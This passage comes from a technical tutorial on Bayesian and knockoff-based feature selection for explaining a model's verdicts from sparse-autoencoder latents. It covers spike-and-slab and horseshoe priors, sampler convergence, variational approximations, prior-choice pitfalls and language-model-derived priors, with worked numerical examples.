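in each run that selects it, and zero in the others. By the proof above, the expected total over all null latents is at most *m*, so the values satisfy the definition on average across the candidates, which is enough here. The analyst averages each latent's values over the runs, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th highest average is at least *m*/(*qk*), and selects the top *k* latents. The share of false selections is then at most *q*/*m* times the total for the null latents, and its expectation is at most *q*.

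If each run also uses level *q*, a latent may have to appear in nearly every run to pass. Running each at *q*/2 typically lowers the requirement to about half the runs, but doubles the minimum number of latents a run can select. The guarantee still depends on exchangeability. If a null latent has better than even odds of scoring higher than its copy, averaging over more copies will only make its selection more consistent.

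## Bayesian selection with spike-and-slab and horseshoe priors

Bayesian selection gives each latent a probability of belonging on the list, whereas knockoffs give only the list and a target error rate for it. The analyst states, as a *prior*, how likely each latent is to matter and how large its effect might be. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the reviews to give the *posterior*. The resulting probabilities depend on the prior, as the next section shows with numbers, and usually also on a linear model of the outcome.

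Suppose the analyst has screened the pool down to 512 latents, expects about 20 of them to matter, and has scaled the verdict and every latent to a variance of 1. The model is

*y* = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₅₁₂*x*₅₁₂ + noise,

and a latent is null for the conditional claim if its coefficient is zero.

### An on/off indicator for each latent

The *spike-and-slab* prior gives each latent an indicator, γⱼ, that is either 1 (on) or 0 (off). If the indicator is off, the latent's coefficient comes from the *spike*, which is either exactly zero or a narrow distribution around zero. If it is on, the coefficient comes from the *slab*, a wide distribution that allows large effects. The prior inclusion probability, *w*, is the probability that an indicator is on before the analyst sees any reviews. Here it is 20/512, or about 0.039.

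With 512 indicators there are about 10¹⁵⁴ combinations, too many to evaluate one by one. *Gibbs sampling* instead starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly redraws each unknown from its distribution given the current values of the others. In the long run, each combination of indicators appears in proportion to its posterior probability. George and McCulloch introduced this approach to variable selection in 1993, and *Stochastic Search Variable Selection (SSVS)* (2015), an encyclopedia entry, calls it the first method to combine Gibbs sampling with layered priors of this kind.

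In George and McCulloch's prior, which *Stochastic search variable selection in JAGS* (2018) demonstrates with code, the spike and the slab are both Gaussian and centred on zero. Let their standard deviations be *s*₀ and *s*₁. One sweep of the sampler then goes as follows:

1. Draw all the coefficients together. Given the indicators and the noise variance σ², they are jointly Gaussian with mean (**X**ᵀ**X** + σ²**D**⁻¹)⁻¹**X**ᵀ**y** and covariance σ²(**X**ᵀ**X** + σ²**D**⁻¹)⁻¹. **X** holds the activities, **y** holds the verdicts, and **D** is a diagonal matrix with *s*₁² for each latent that is on and *s*₀² for each that is off.
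2. Draw σ² given the coefficients.
3. Go through the latents in turn and draw each indicator given its coefficient.

In the third step, the odds that the indicator is on are

*w*/(1 − *w*) × *s*₀/*s*₁ × exp[½*b*ⱼ²(1/*s*₀² − 1/*s*₁²)].

The first factor is the prior odds. The other two compare how well the slab and the spike account for the current coefficient. With *s*₀ = 0.02 and *s*₁ = 0.2, the probabilities are as follows.

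| Current coefficient | Probability that the indicator is on |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% |
| 0.05 | 8% |
| 0.07 | 64% |
| 0.10 | 99.9% |

This version of the sampler fails if the spike is exactly zero. Once an indicator is off, it can never switch back on, because its coefficient is exactly zero and the slab would never produce that value.

The remedy is to average over the coefficients mathematically and sample only the indicators. Mai, Quiroz and Tran (2026), in *Bayesian variable selection via collapsed importance-weighted variational inference over discrete model spaces*, give the probability of the data for any set of included features when the slab has the same variance as the noise. It follows from their formula that the odds of switching latent *j* on, given all the other indicators, are

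prior odds × √(|**M**₀|/|**M**₁|) × (*R*₀/*R*₁)⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ᐟ².

The subscripts 0 and 1 refer to the model without and with latent *j*, and *n* is the number of reviews. *R* is roughly the variation in the verdict that the model leaves unexplained. **M** is **X**ᵀ**X** for the included latents plus the identity matrix, and its determinant penalises the extra coefficient. With 1,000 reviews and a latent uncorrelated with those already included, the penalty is a factor of about 1/32. If the latent correlates at 0.10 with the unexplained part of the verdict, the better fit contributes a factor of about 151. The odds are then 0.041 × 151/32 ≈ 0.19, or a probability of 16%. At a correlation of 0.15, the probability is 99%.

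### From draws to probabilities

The analyst discards the early sweeps, which still depend on the starting values, and counts how often each indicator is on in the rest. If γⱼ is on in 8,700 of 10,000 sweeps, the *posterior inclusion probability* of latent *j* is 0.87.

These probabilities can also be used to estimate the share of false selections. Suppose an analyst selects four latents with inclusion probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.87 and 0.60. The expected number of null latents among them is 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.13 + 0.40 = 0.59, or 15% of the selection. Without the fourth latent, it is 0.19 out of three, or 6%. Unlike the FDR guarantee of knockoffs, this estimate applies to the specific list selected, but its accuracy depends on the prior and the linear model.

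A common cut-off is 0.5, which Barbieri and Berger proposed in *Optimal predictive model selection*. They call the resulting set of features the *median probability model* and report that it typically predicts considerably better than the single most probable model. Their aim was prediction, though, and if every selected latent only just passes 0.5, nearly half of them could be null.

### The horseshoe prior

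The *horseshoe* prior has no indicators. It gives every coefficient a Gaussian distribution with its own standard deviation:

*b*ⱼ ~ Normal(0, τ²λⱼ²).

The *global scale* τ shrinks all the coefficients towards zero. Each coefficient also has a *local scale* λⱼ, drawn from a half-Cauchy distribution, which is the positive half of a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. Most local scales are moderate, but a few can be large enough to offset the shrinkage from τ.

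For uncorrelated latents, the posterior mean of a coefficient, given the scales, is (1 − κⱼ) times its ordinary least-squares estimate, where

κⱼ = 1/(1 + *n*τ²λⱼ²/σ²).

This *shrinkage factor*, κ, is near 1 when the prior shrinks the estimate almost to zero and near 0 when the prior barely changes it. If *n*τ²/σ² is 1, a local scale of 0.1 gives a κ of 0.99, and a local scale of 10 gives 0.01. The prior distribution of κ is then U-shaped, like a horseshoe, with 41% of its probability within 0.1 of 0 or 1. The horseshoe therefore shrinks large effects much less than the lasso does.

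*To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025), a comparison of ways to fit such models, gives a formula for the global scale when the analyst expects *p*₀ of *p* features to matter:

τ₀ = *p*₀/(*p* − *p*₀) × σ/√*n*.

With this value, the prior average of 1 − κ is exactly *p*₀/*p*. If *p*₀ = 20 and *p* = 512, the expected sum of 1 − κ over all latents is therefore 20.

The heavy tails can be a problem when the data say little about a large coefficient. In a logistic regression, for example, a latent that perfectly separates positive from negative reviews fits better and better as its coefficient grows, and the horseshoe does little to stop it. The *regularised horseshoe* replaces λⱼ² with

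*c*²λⱼ²/(*c*² + τ²λⱼ²).

This barely changes the prior when τλⱼ is much smaller than *c*, but when τλⱼ is much larger, the coefficient's standard deviation levels off at about *c*. With *c* = 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.05 stays at about 0.05, while one of 5 drops to about 0.5.

### Selecting from a continuous posterior

The horseshoe, like any continuous prior, gives zero posterior probability to a coefficient being exactly zero, so the analyst needs a separate rule for selecting latents. One option is to select a latent if the average of 1 − κ, the share of its estimate that remains after shrinkage, exceeds 0.5. This resembles the cut-off on inclusion probabilities, but 1 − κ is not the probability that the latent matters. Another option is to select a latent if a 95% posterior interval for its coefficient excludes zero.

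A third rule also requires the effect to be large enough to matter. *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (Madaleno, Sand and colleagues, 2025) uses it to look for causes whose effects stay the same across settings. The rule defines a zone of negligible effects around zero and compares it with the narrowest interval that holds 95% of the posterior. The effect counts as real if the interval lies wholly outside the zone, and as practically zero if it lies wholly inside. Otherwise, the matter is undecided.

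The rule is sensible, but their choice of zone undermines it. The zone is 0.2 posterior standard deviations wide, centered on zero, while a 95% interval for a roughly Gaussian posterior is about 3.9 standard deviations wide. The interval can't fit inside the zone, so the rule can never classify an effect as negligible. The zone also shrinks as the sample grows, so with enough data even a trivial effect will count as real. An analyst studying verdicts could instead fix the zone's limits in advance, for example at the smallest shift in log-probability worth explaining.

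### Comparing the two priors

| | Spike-and-slab | Horseshoe |
|---|---|---|
| Main output | A probability for each latent and each set of latents | A distribution for each coefficient |
| Selection rule | A cut-off on the probabilities | An added rule on intervals or shrinkage |
| Usual sampler | Redraws indicators one at a time | Redraws the coefficients in a block |
| Main sampling difficulty | Moving between very different sets of latents | Heavy tails and strongly correlated coefficients |

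The horseshoe usually takes less computation to sample than the spike-and-slab. *Shrinkage prior for implicit generative models* (2026) uses it for a neural network because the spike-and-slab's indicators create a combinatorial search and prevent efficient updates of many parameters at once. The horseshoe also works with *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, a sampler that uses the slope of the posterior to propose distant moves. This sampler can't handle on/off indicators directly, because the posterior has no slope with respect to them.

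The spike-and-slab's output is more directly useful to an analyst who wants to know which latents matter. The horseshoe is a better fit for predicting the verdict or estimating effect sizes.

### Near-duplicates share the probability

Suppose two latents correlate at 0.99 with each other and each correlates at 0.20 with the verdict, and no other latent is relevant. With 1,000 reviews and the same prior as before, the formula from Mai and colleagues gives these posterior probabilities.

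| Latents in the model | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only *x*₁ | 49.8% |
| Only *x*₂ | 49.8% |
| Both | 0.5% |
| Neither | Less than 0.0001% |

At least one of the two latents almost certainly belongs in the model, yet each has an inclusion probability of only 0.502. A cut-off of 0.9 would drop both. A cut-off of 0.5 would keep both, but only by a margin of 0.002. With three such latents, each would have an inclusion probability of about one third, so a cut-off of 0.5 would drop all of them. Barbieri and Berger describe a case in which every inclusion probability is below one half, so their rule selects no features and predicts very poorly.

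Splitting the probability between duplicates is still more informative than the lasso's near-arbitrary choice of one. If the correlations with the verdict were 0.200 and 0.196, the inclusion probabilities would be about 0.70 and 0.31, which shows that *x*₂ is almost as good a candidate as *x*₁.

The remedy is to report inclusion probabilities for groups of near-duplicate latents. The analyst forms the groups using only the latents' correlations with one another, then counts the sweeps in which at least one member of a group is on, which takes no further sampling. In the example, the group's inclusion probability is above 99.9999%. *Methods and Tools for Bayesian Variable Selection and Model Averaging* (2016) also describes *conditional inclusion probabilities*, which can reveal groups that the analyst has missed. Here, *x*₂ has about a 1% chance of being on when *x*₁ is on and almost a 100%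 chance when *x*₁ is off, so the two are substitutes.

However, a large group of copies has a higher prior probability of inclusion than a single feature. If each of ten copies has a prior inclusion probability of 3.9%, the prior probability that at least one is included is 33%. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) discusses *dilution priors*, which give a lower prior probability to features that have copies. A prior of 0.4% for each of the ten would reduce the group's probability to 3.9%. The paper notes that this treats the group like a single feature but makes each copy even less likely to pass a cut-off on its own, so dilution priors make sense only if the analyst reports groups.

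### False certainty from a stuck sampler

The probabilities in the table are exact, but a sampler estimates them by moving between "only *x*₁" and "only *x*₂". Since it changes one indicator at a time, it must pass through "both" or "neither", which are improbable. With the prior above, it switches between the two models about once in 100 sweeps. A run of 10,000 sweeps therefore gives about as much information on γ₁ as 100 independent draws, and the estimate of 0.502 has a standard error of about 0.05.

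With all 32,768 latents in the pool and 50 expected to matter, the prior odds of adding a second latent are much lower, so the sampler crosses from one latent to the other only about once in 2,700 sweeps. A run of 1,000 sweeps then has about a 70% chance of never crossing. A run that never crosses would put one latent's inclusion probability at about 1 and the other's at about 0. An analyst who trusted it would report the first latent as certain, even though the data can't distinguish the two.

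Several checks can reveal the problem:

- *Several chains.* The analyst runs the sampler from very different starting points, such as no latents on, a random set on, and each member of a duplicate pair on by itself. A statistic called R̂ compares the variance across all the chains with the variance within each one. It should be close to 1, and a common limit is 1.01.
- *Effective sample size.* This is the number of draws divided by 1 + 2 × (the sum of the correlations between draws one sweep apart, two sweeps apart, and so on). *To MCMC or not to MCMC* cites 400 as a common minimum. The run of 10,000 sweeps above would fall well short.
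- *Simulated data.* The analyst draws indicators and coefficients from the prior, computes artificial verdicts from the real activities, and runs the sampler on them. Over many repetitions, about 80% of the latents with an inclusion probability near 0.8 should be ones whose indicator was on in the simulation.

If an inclusion indicator stays on throughout two chains and off throughout two others, R̂ is undefined because the variance within each chain is zero. The analyst should then compare the inclusion probabilities from each chain directly. If every chain starts from the lasso's selection, they may all get stuck in the same region, so their agreement doesn't show that they have converged.

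Longer runs help, but adding a move that switches one latent off and a correlated one on in a single step often helps more. In the example, the sampler would accept nearly every such swap, because the two models are equally probable.

### Full sampling against faster approximations

*Variational inference* replaces sampling with optimisation. It searches a simple family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. The simplest version, *mean-field*, treats the unknowns as independent.

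Variational approximation can be much faster than sampling. For a yes/no outcome, *Mean-field Variational Bayes for Sparse Probit Regression* (2026) compared a mean-field method with full sampling in two scenarios. With 200 features and 1,000 observations, the approximation took 0.93 seconds and sampling took 48.5, and the two selected features about equally well. In the harder scenario, the approximation took 27 seconds and sampling took about 17 hours. *Variational empirical Bayes variable selection in high-dimensional logistic regression* (2025) reports 0.05 to 0.1 seconds for its approximation and about 30 for sampling, with similar inclusion probabilities.

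Independence is a poor assumption for near-duplicates. Li, Golub and Lu (2026), in *Adaptive mixture variational inference for spike-and-slab regression*, point out that if two latents each have an inclusion probability of one half, a mean-field approximation with the same probabilities assigns one quarter to each of the four combinations. The probability that at least one latent is on falls from nearly 1 to 0.75, so reporting groups no longer solves the problem. The approximation may also include one latent and leave out the other, as a stuck sampler can. *A flexible empirical Bayes approach to multiple linear regression* (2022), which also uses a variational method, warns that its inclusion probabilities don't properly account for correlated variables and should serve only as a rough guide.

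Li and colleagues use a mixture of several mean-field distributions, so that one component can favour *x*₁ and another *x*₂. They simulated datasets of 80 observations with five relevant features, one or two of which were in groups of three correlated features. With ten candidates, they could compute the exact posterior by listing all 1,024 combinations, and the mixture gave more accurate inclusion probabilities than plain mean-field on all 250 of these datasets. With 20 or 30 candidates, its average error was 25% to 41% lower, but with 100 there was no clear improvement.

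The mixture did worst in the design with two groups and a correlation of 0.99, which is where analysts of latents would need it most. It reduced the error in the joint probabilities of the grouped features by only 13%, to 0.646. This error is the largest gap between the approximate and exact probabilities of any statement about which grouped features are on, so it can't exceed 1.

Mai and colleagues keep the independent form but maximise a different objective, which averages over *N* samples at once and penalises an approximation more heavily for missing plausible combinations. They prove that, under certain conditions, the inclusion probabilities converge to the exact ones as *N* grows, even when the indicators depend on one another. The bound on the error shrinks slowly, and halving it takes 16 times as many samples. In simulations with neighbouring features correlated at 0.8, the method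 gave more accurate inclusion probabilities than standard mean-field at 30 and 1,000 features. With 1,000 features, it took 10 to 16 seconds, compared with 35 for the standard version.

For 1,000 features, Mai and colleagues used a Gibbs run of 100,000 iterations as the reference, though they treat it as only an approximation. For 5,000 features they had no suitable reference. An analyst with 32,768 latents would therefore find it hard to check a fast approximation against full sampling, and planted signals would be a more practical test.

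For the regularised horseshoe, *To MCMC or not to MCMC* compared mean-field with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on simulated data with 100 observations and 20 to 1,000 features. Mean-field was 7 to 30 times faster, and its squared prediction error was 3% to 90% higher. Results varied more on real datasets. Some fits were 100 to 400 times faster with similar or better predictions, but others were 30 times faster with more than a hundred times the error. These results are weak evidence about selection, because two near-duplicate features give almost the same predictions, so an approximation can predict well after choosing the wrong one.

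### Applications to neurons

Few published studies use spike-and-slab or horseshoe priors to select units inside a network, and those described here select neurons or larger components, not SAE latents. In *Neural Feature Governance*, Seunda Ekwe, Tenga Shako and Fokoué (2026) give each neuron in a small feedforward network an inclusion probability. They first prune the network, then train it with a spike-and-slab prior using mean-field inference, choose how many neurons to keep in each layer, and retrain the smaller network. On images of handwritten digits, they report keeping as few as 8% of the original neurons.

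They find the most probable number of active neurons in a layer, treating the indicators as independent, and keep that many of the highest-ranked neurons. They avoid a fixed cut-off of 0.5 because it selects nothing if no neuron reaches it. If three near-copies each have an inclusion probability of one third, the most probable number is one. The rule would then keep one copy where the fixed cut-off would keep none, but the choice among the three would be arbitrary.

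The horseshoe has similar uses. *Shrinkage prior for implicit generative models* cites 2019 work that placed it on a neural network's nodes to switch off unneeded ones. In *Horseshoe Mixtures-of-Experts (HS-MoE)*, Polson and Sokolov (2026) propose it for the part of a model that chooses which of many subnetworks, called experts, process each input.

All of these methods apply the prior while training the network, so they produce a new, sparser network. A neuron's inclusion probability then describes how useful the neuron is to that new network. An analyst explaining an existing model's verdicts has to leave the model unchanged, as this section's regression on recorded activities does. That regression is manageable with 512 latents and a few thousand reviews.

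## How the choice of prior creates or hides selections

Before fitting a spike-and-slab model, the analyst must choose a prior inclusion probability and a slab width. A poor choice of either can lead to selecting many null latents or missing real ones.

A prior inclusion probability of 0.5 makes every set of latents equally probable, which looks neutral, but it puts the expected number of real latents at 16,384, with a standard deviation of only 91. Under this prior, the probability that 50 or fewer latents are real, as in the running example, is less than 1 in 10⁹⁷⁰⁰. An analyst who has no idea how many latents matter should not use a prior that rules out almost every number except those near 16,384.

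### The Bayes factor for one latent

The *Bayes factor* is the probability of the data if the latent is linked to the verdict, divided by the probability of the data if the latent is null. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds.

Suppose the latents are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Let *z* be a latent's estimated coefficient divided by its standard error, *n* the number of reviews, and τ the slab's standard deviation in units of the noise.

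- If the latent is null, *z* has a normal distribution with variance 1.
- If it is linked, its true coefficient, measured in standard errors, has variance *n*τ² under the slab. Sampling error adds 1, so *z* has variance 1 + *n*τ².

Dividing the second density by the first gives

Bayes factor = (1 + *n*τ²)^(−1/2) × exp[*z*²*n*τ² / (2(1 + *n*τ²))].

The first factor is a penalty for spreading the slab over many possible effect sizes. The second grows with the evidence.

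If the analyst selects every latent with a posterior probability above 0.5, the formula gives the smallest *z* that passes. The table shows how many of 32,768 latents would pass if all were null, and how often a latent with a true effect of five standard errors would pass.

| Prior inclusion probability | *n*τ² | Smallest *z* selected | Expected false selections | Chance of selecting the real latent |
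|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.18 | 7,800 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 99 | 2.16 | 1,000 | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 9,999 | 3.04 | 80 | 98% |
| 10/32,768 | 1 | 5.81 | 0.0002 | 21% |
| 10/32,768 | 99 | 4.58 | 0.15 | 66% |
| 10/32,768 | 9,999 | 5.04 | 0.015 | 48% |

With 1,000 reviews, the three values of *n*τ² correspond to slab widths of about 0.03, 0.3 and 3 times the noise. At a prior of 0.5, widening the slab from 0.03 to 3 times the noise removes 99% of the false selections. The resulting threshold of 3.04 would be the same for ten candidates as for 32,768, so widening the slab does not correct for the size of the search.

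At the lower prior, a slab that is too narrow or too wide causes real latents to be missed. A wide slab carries a large penalty. With a narrow slab, even strong evidence raises the odds slowly, because at *n*τ² = 1 the exponent is only half as large as it would be with a very wide slab.

### The Lindley and Bartlett paradoxes

A latent with a *z* of 3 has a p-value of 0.0027, regardless of the number of reviews. Its Bayes factor is 8.6 when *n*τ² is 99, 0.90 when it is 9,999, and 0.09 when it is 999,999. The same p-value can therefore be evidence for a link or evidence against one, at odds of 11 to 1 in the last case.

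Dennis Lindley described this conflict in 1957 for a growing sample and a fixed slab. With τ = 1 and a million reviews, a *z* of 3 corresponds to a coefficient of 0.003 times the noise. The slab makes a coefficient this small very improbable, so a coefficient of exactly zero explains the estimate better. That conclusion is reasonable if the analyst expects linked latents to have effects about as large as the noise, but the slab is too wide if small effects also matter.

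Maurice Bartlett pointed out in the same year that widening the slab has the same effect when the data stay fixed. An analyst may widen it to avoid committing to an effect size, which usually does little harm when the aim is only to estimate a coefficient. But in selection, widening the slab pushes every Bayes factor towards zero until no latent passes. The analyst can't use a completely flat slab either. Scott and Berger (2010), in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*, note that such priors generally leave the Bayes factor defined only up to an arbitrary constant.

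### Learning the inclusion probability from the data

The Bayes factor penalizes complicated models, but this penalty doesn't correct for multiple testing. As Scott and Berger explain, the Bayes factor between two fixed models stays the same however many other candidates the analyst adds. Any correction therefore has to come from the models' prior probabilities.

One way to get it is to treat the inclusion probability *w* as unknown, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. If most latents look null, the posterior for *w* moves towards zero, and each remaining latent needs stronger evidence. Averaging over *w* gives a particular set of *k* latents out of *m* the prior probability

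1 / [(*m* + 1) × the number of possible sets of size *k*].

Adding one more latent to a set of *k* then lowers the prior probability by a factor of (*m* − *k*)/(*k* + 1). With *m* = 32,768 candidates, the factor is 32,768 for the first latent and about 642 for the fifty-first. If *w* is fixed at 0.5 instead, the factor is always 1.

Each latent has a prior inclusion probability of 0.5 whether *w* is fixed at 0.5 or given a uniform prior. But fixing *w* makes the inclusion indicators independent, so evidence that thousands of latents are null doesn't change the inclusion probability of the next one. An analyst who reports only "a prior inclusion probability of 0.5" therefore hasn't specified which prior they used.

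Scott and Berger simulated a dataset with ten real features and added more and more columns of noise. They counted a noise feature as a false positive if its inclusion probability was at least 0.5.

| Noise features | False positives, *w* fixed at 0.5 | False positives, *w* learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 40 | 5 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 |

The correction reduces power. The inclusion probability of one real feature of moderate strength fell from 91% with one noise feature to 34% with 90, where a cut-off of 50% would have dropped it. With *w* fixed, its probability rose from 97% to 99%. These figures come from a single dataset, but the theory predicts the same pattern.

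On real measurements of ozone near Los Angeles, with 65 candidate terms, learning *w* lowered one variable's inclusion probability from 0.83 to 0.42. Among the 17 terms that Scott and Berger list, the probability fell for 14, stayed the same for one and rose for two, including an interaction that went from 0.71 to 0.86. These are exceptions to their description of all the variables as less impressive after the correction. When features are correlated, a stricter prior can shift probability from one feature to another as well as lowering the total.

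### When the estimated probability collapses to zero

In *empirical Bayes*, the analyst finds the single value of *w* that makes the data most probable and treats it as known, instead of averaging over *w*. This also corrects for multiplicity, but Scott and Berger prove that it can fail badly. If the model with no features gives the data the highest probability, even by a small margin, the estimate of *w* is exactly zero and every feature is excluded with certainty. If the model with every feature does, the estimate is 1 and every feature is included with certainty.

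For any *w*, the probability of the data is a weighted average of its probabilities under the individual models, so it can't exceed the probability under the best one. It can equal that maximum only if the best model gets all the weight, which is possible only for the empty model, at *w* = 0, and the full model, at *w* = 1.

In simulations with 14 candidate features, the estimate of *w* was exactly 0 or 1 in 16% of datasets with 16 observations and nearly 15% of datasets with 60, so the extra data barely helped. In a real analysis of economic growth in 30 countries, with 22 candidate explanations, Scott and Berger used a cut-off of 0.5 and selected four explanations when they averaged over *w* and two when they estimated it.

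Fourteen features give little information about *w*, and an estimate of zero should be rarer in a large pool. For uncorrelated latents, the estimate is zero only if the average Bayes factor is at most 1. With 32,768 latents, a single Bayes factor above 32,768 is enough to make the estimate positive. This requires a *z* of about 5.1 when *n*τ² is 99. A search with only weak links could still give an estimate of zero. Averaging over *w* instead of estimating it avoids this risk.

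The prior on *w* can also include a rough guess. For example, Beta(1, 654) has a mean of 1/655, or about 50 of 32,768 latents, and leaves a 5% chance that *w* is equivalent to more than 150 latents.

### The two-groups model and the Bayesian FDR

Bradley Efron's *two-groups model* applies the same idea directly to the test statistics. Each latent is either null or linked, and the density of *z* over the whole pool is

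*f*(*z*) = (1 − *w*)*f*₀(*z*) + *wf*₁(*z*),

where *f*₀ is the density for null latents and *f*₁ the density for linked ones. The probability that a latent with a given *z* is null is (1 − *w*)*f*₀(*z*)/*f*(*z*). Efron calls this the *local false discovery rate*, and it equals one minus the posterior inclusion probability. Its average over the selected latents is the *Bayesian FDR*.

With thousands of latents, the analyst can estimate *f* from the histogram of *z*-values instead of assuming a slab. Suppose 60 of 32,768 latents have |*z*| ≥ 3.5. If every latent were null, chance would produce about 15, so the estimated share of false selections is at most about 15/60, or 25%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure uses the same calculation, since its condition *p*₍ₖ₎ ≤ α*k*/*m* is equivalent to *mp*₍ₖ₎/*k* ≤ α. It therefore corresponds to a two-groups analysis with *w* set to zero in the numerator,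 which makes it slightly conservative.

The Bayesian FDR and the frequentist FDR average over different things. The frequentist rate keeps the true coefficients fixed and averages over possible samples, counting an empty selection as zero. The Bayesian rate takes the sample as given and averages over the coefficients that the posterior allows. If the coefficients really do come from the prior and the model is right, the Bayesian estimate is correct on average over repeated analyses. For one fixed set of coefficients, the two rates are close when

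- the pool is large and its latents are not too strongly dependent
- the assumed or estimated *w* and *f*₁ match the actual mix of effects
- the search rarely returns an empty list.

With the wrong prior, the Bayesian estimate of the false discovery proportion can be far too low. In the second row of the first table, all 32,768 latents are null and about 1,000 pass. Those 1,000 have an average posterior probability of being null of about 32%, so the analyst would report that roughly a third of them are false discoveries, when in fact all of them are.

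### The global scale of the horseshoe

The horseshoe has no inclusion probability, but its global scale has a similar role. Many analysts give the global scale a half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 1, a setting that *To MCMC or not to MCMC* describes as common. Piironen and Vehtari (2016), in *On the Hyperprior Choice for the Global Shrinkage Parameter*, show what this implies. They measure the size of a model by its effective number of active features, the sum of 1 − κ over all *D* candidates, where κ is the shrinkage factor. If *a* is the global scale multiplied by √*n*/σ, the prior average of this number is

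*D* × *a*/(1 + *a*).

With 32,768 latents, 4,096 observations and unit noise, a global scale of 1 makes *a* equal to 64, so the prior implies an average of 32,768 × 64/65, or about 32,000, active latents. Their rule for the global scale, given in the previous section, sets this average equal to the analyst's guess of how many latents are active. A guess of 10 gives a scale of about 0.000005. For a yes/no outcome, they suggest approximating σ as 2, which doubles the scale.

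They recommend using this value as the scale of a half-Cauchy prior, which lets the data move the global scale further from the guess than a half-normal prior would. In the running example, the choices imply these numbers of active latents.

| Prior on the global scale | Median of the expected number active | Chance that it exceeds 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 32,264 | Over 99.9% |
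| Half-Cauchy, scale 0.000005 | 10 | 6% |
| Half-normal, scale 0.000005 | 7 | Practically zero |

Informative data can overcome a bad scale, but high-dimensional data are often not informative enough. Piironen and Vehtari fitted a logistic regression to an ovarian cancer dataset with 1,536 genes and only 54 observations. With a scale of 1, the posterior for the number of active genes was almost the same as the prior, and some coefficients were in the hundreds. Setting the scale from a guess that three genes were relevant gave far more plausible results. They suspect that correlations between genes made the global scale hard to learn, and correlated latents would cause the same problem.

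The guess need not be accurate. On four cancer datasets, a fairly wide range of guesses gave better predictions than a scale of 1. But a guess that was much too small gave bad predictions on some of the regression data, even with the heavy-tailed half-Cauchy prior.

*Default Bayesian analysis with global-local shrinkage priors* (2015) is more reassuring. With one nonzero effect of size 10 among many zeros, prior scales of 0.5, 1 and 5 gave very similar posteriors. However, those scales differ by at most a factor of ten, whereas 1 and 0.000005 differ by a factor of about 200,000. The paper also estimated the sum of the squared effects, which a single large effect dominates, rather than selecting features.

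Piironen and Vehtari (2017), in *Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors*, show that the regularised horseshoe resembles a spike-and-slab with a slab of finite width, while the original horseshoe resembles one with an infinitely wide slab. For an analyst who already has a spike-and-slab prior in mind, *Identifying treatment effect heterogeneity in dose-finding trials using Bayesian hierarchical models* (2018) suggests drawing coefficients from horseshoes with different global scales and choosing the scale whose draws best match those from the spike-and-slab.

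### A default of 0.5 in use

The fixed prior of 0.5 is still used, for example in *A Representation-Learning Item Response Model for Identifying Behaviorally Important Actions* (Park, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2026). Using computer logs from 1,996 people who took an international test of adult skills, they looked for actions, such as sorting a spreadsheet, that were associated with a correct answer after accounting for the person's ability and the item's difficulty. The prior implied that about 1,012 of the 2,025 combinations of action and item were important, but they selected 126.

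The selection rule is much stricter than a cut-off of 0.5 on the inclusion probability. It requires a 95% posterior interval for the action's effect to exclude zero, and the effect counts as zero in every draw where the indicator is off, so an action needs an inclusion probability of about 0.95, or a Bayes factor of 19. For uncorrelated features with *n*τ² = 99, only about two of 2,025 null features would reach that. The strict rule probably makes up for much of the harm from the prior. But if the prior were 0.05, close to the share of actions selected, an action that only just passed would have an inclusion probability of 0.5.

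We can't tell from Park and colleagues' simulation how many of the 126 are false. They report an average *area under the curve* of 0.936, which is the probability that a randomly chosen important action ranks above a randomly chosen unimportant one. This measure doesn't depend on the cut-off, so we can't use it to find the share of null features that the rule selects. They also set the true effects to the sizes estimated for the selected actions. Selection tends to inflate such estimates, which would make the simulated actions easier to find than real ones.

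For one item, choosing the correct answer from a menu had an estimated effect of 6.27, because almost everyone who chose it got the item right. Data like these put almost no upper limit on the coefficient, so its reported size also depends heavily on the slab. Park and colleagues rightly warn against comparing this estimate with other effects.

### Priors from language models

The analyst can also give different candidates different prior probabilities. Skinner, Guo and Li (2026), in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, ask a language model to rate each feature's likely importance from 1 to 5, based on its description. They turn the rating *r*ⱼ into a prior inclusion probability:

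*w*ⱼ = *s* × *r*ⱼ^η / (the average of *r*^η over all features).

Here *s* is the share of features the analyst expects to matter, and η controls how much the ratings count. When η = 0, every feature gets the same probability, *s*.

Suppose an analyst expects 20 of 512 latents to matter, and the language model rates a tenth of them 5 and the rest 1. With η = 2, the prior probability is 29% for a latent rated 5 and 1.1% for one rated 1. If both latents have a Bayes factor of 10, their posterior probabilities are 80% and 10%, so the analyst selects the first but not the second only because their ratings differ.

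To guard against bad ratings, Skinner and colleagues put half the prior probability for η on zero and learn η along with the other parameters. They simulated 1,000 features, 20 of them relevant, with ratings that ranged from random to perfect. Compared with an ordinary spike-and-slab prior, random ratings barely changed the results and good ratings improved them greatly. LLM-Lasso, an earlier method that uses ratings to adjust the lasso penalty, was less robust. With mediocre ratings and 100 observations, it selected 35.6% of the irrelevant features with the top rating and none of the relevant features with the lowest rating.

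They also predicted a marker of kidney injury after heart surgery in five groups of 163 to 265 patients, using more than 1,000 predictors and ratings from GPT-5.2. The spike-and-slab's prediction error fell in all five groups, by 5% on average. When they asked the language model for the inclusion probabilities directly, the error rose in all five groups, and by about half in one of them. Asking for ratings and learning *s* from the data is clearly the better design, though prediction error is only indirect evidence about selection.

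The ratings also led the method to select blood transfusion during surgery, which the ordinary spike-and-slab had missed. Skinner and colleagues count this as a success because medical studies have linked transfusion to kidney injury. But the language model had probably learned about those studies in training, so they don't independently confirm the result.

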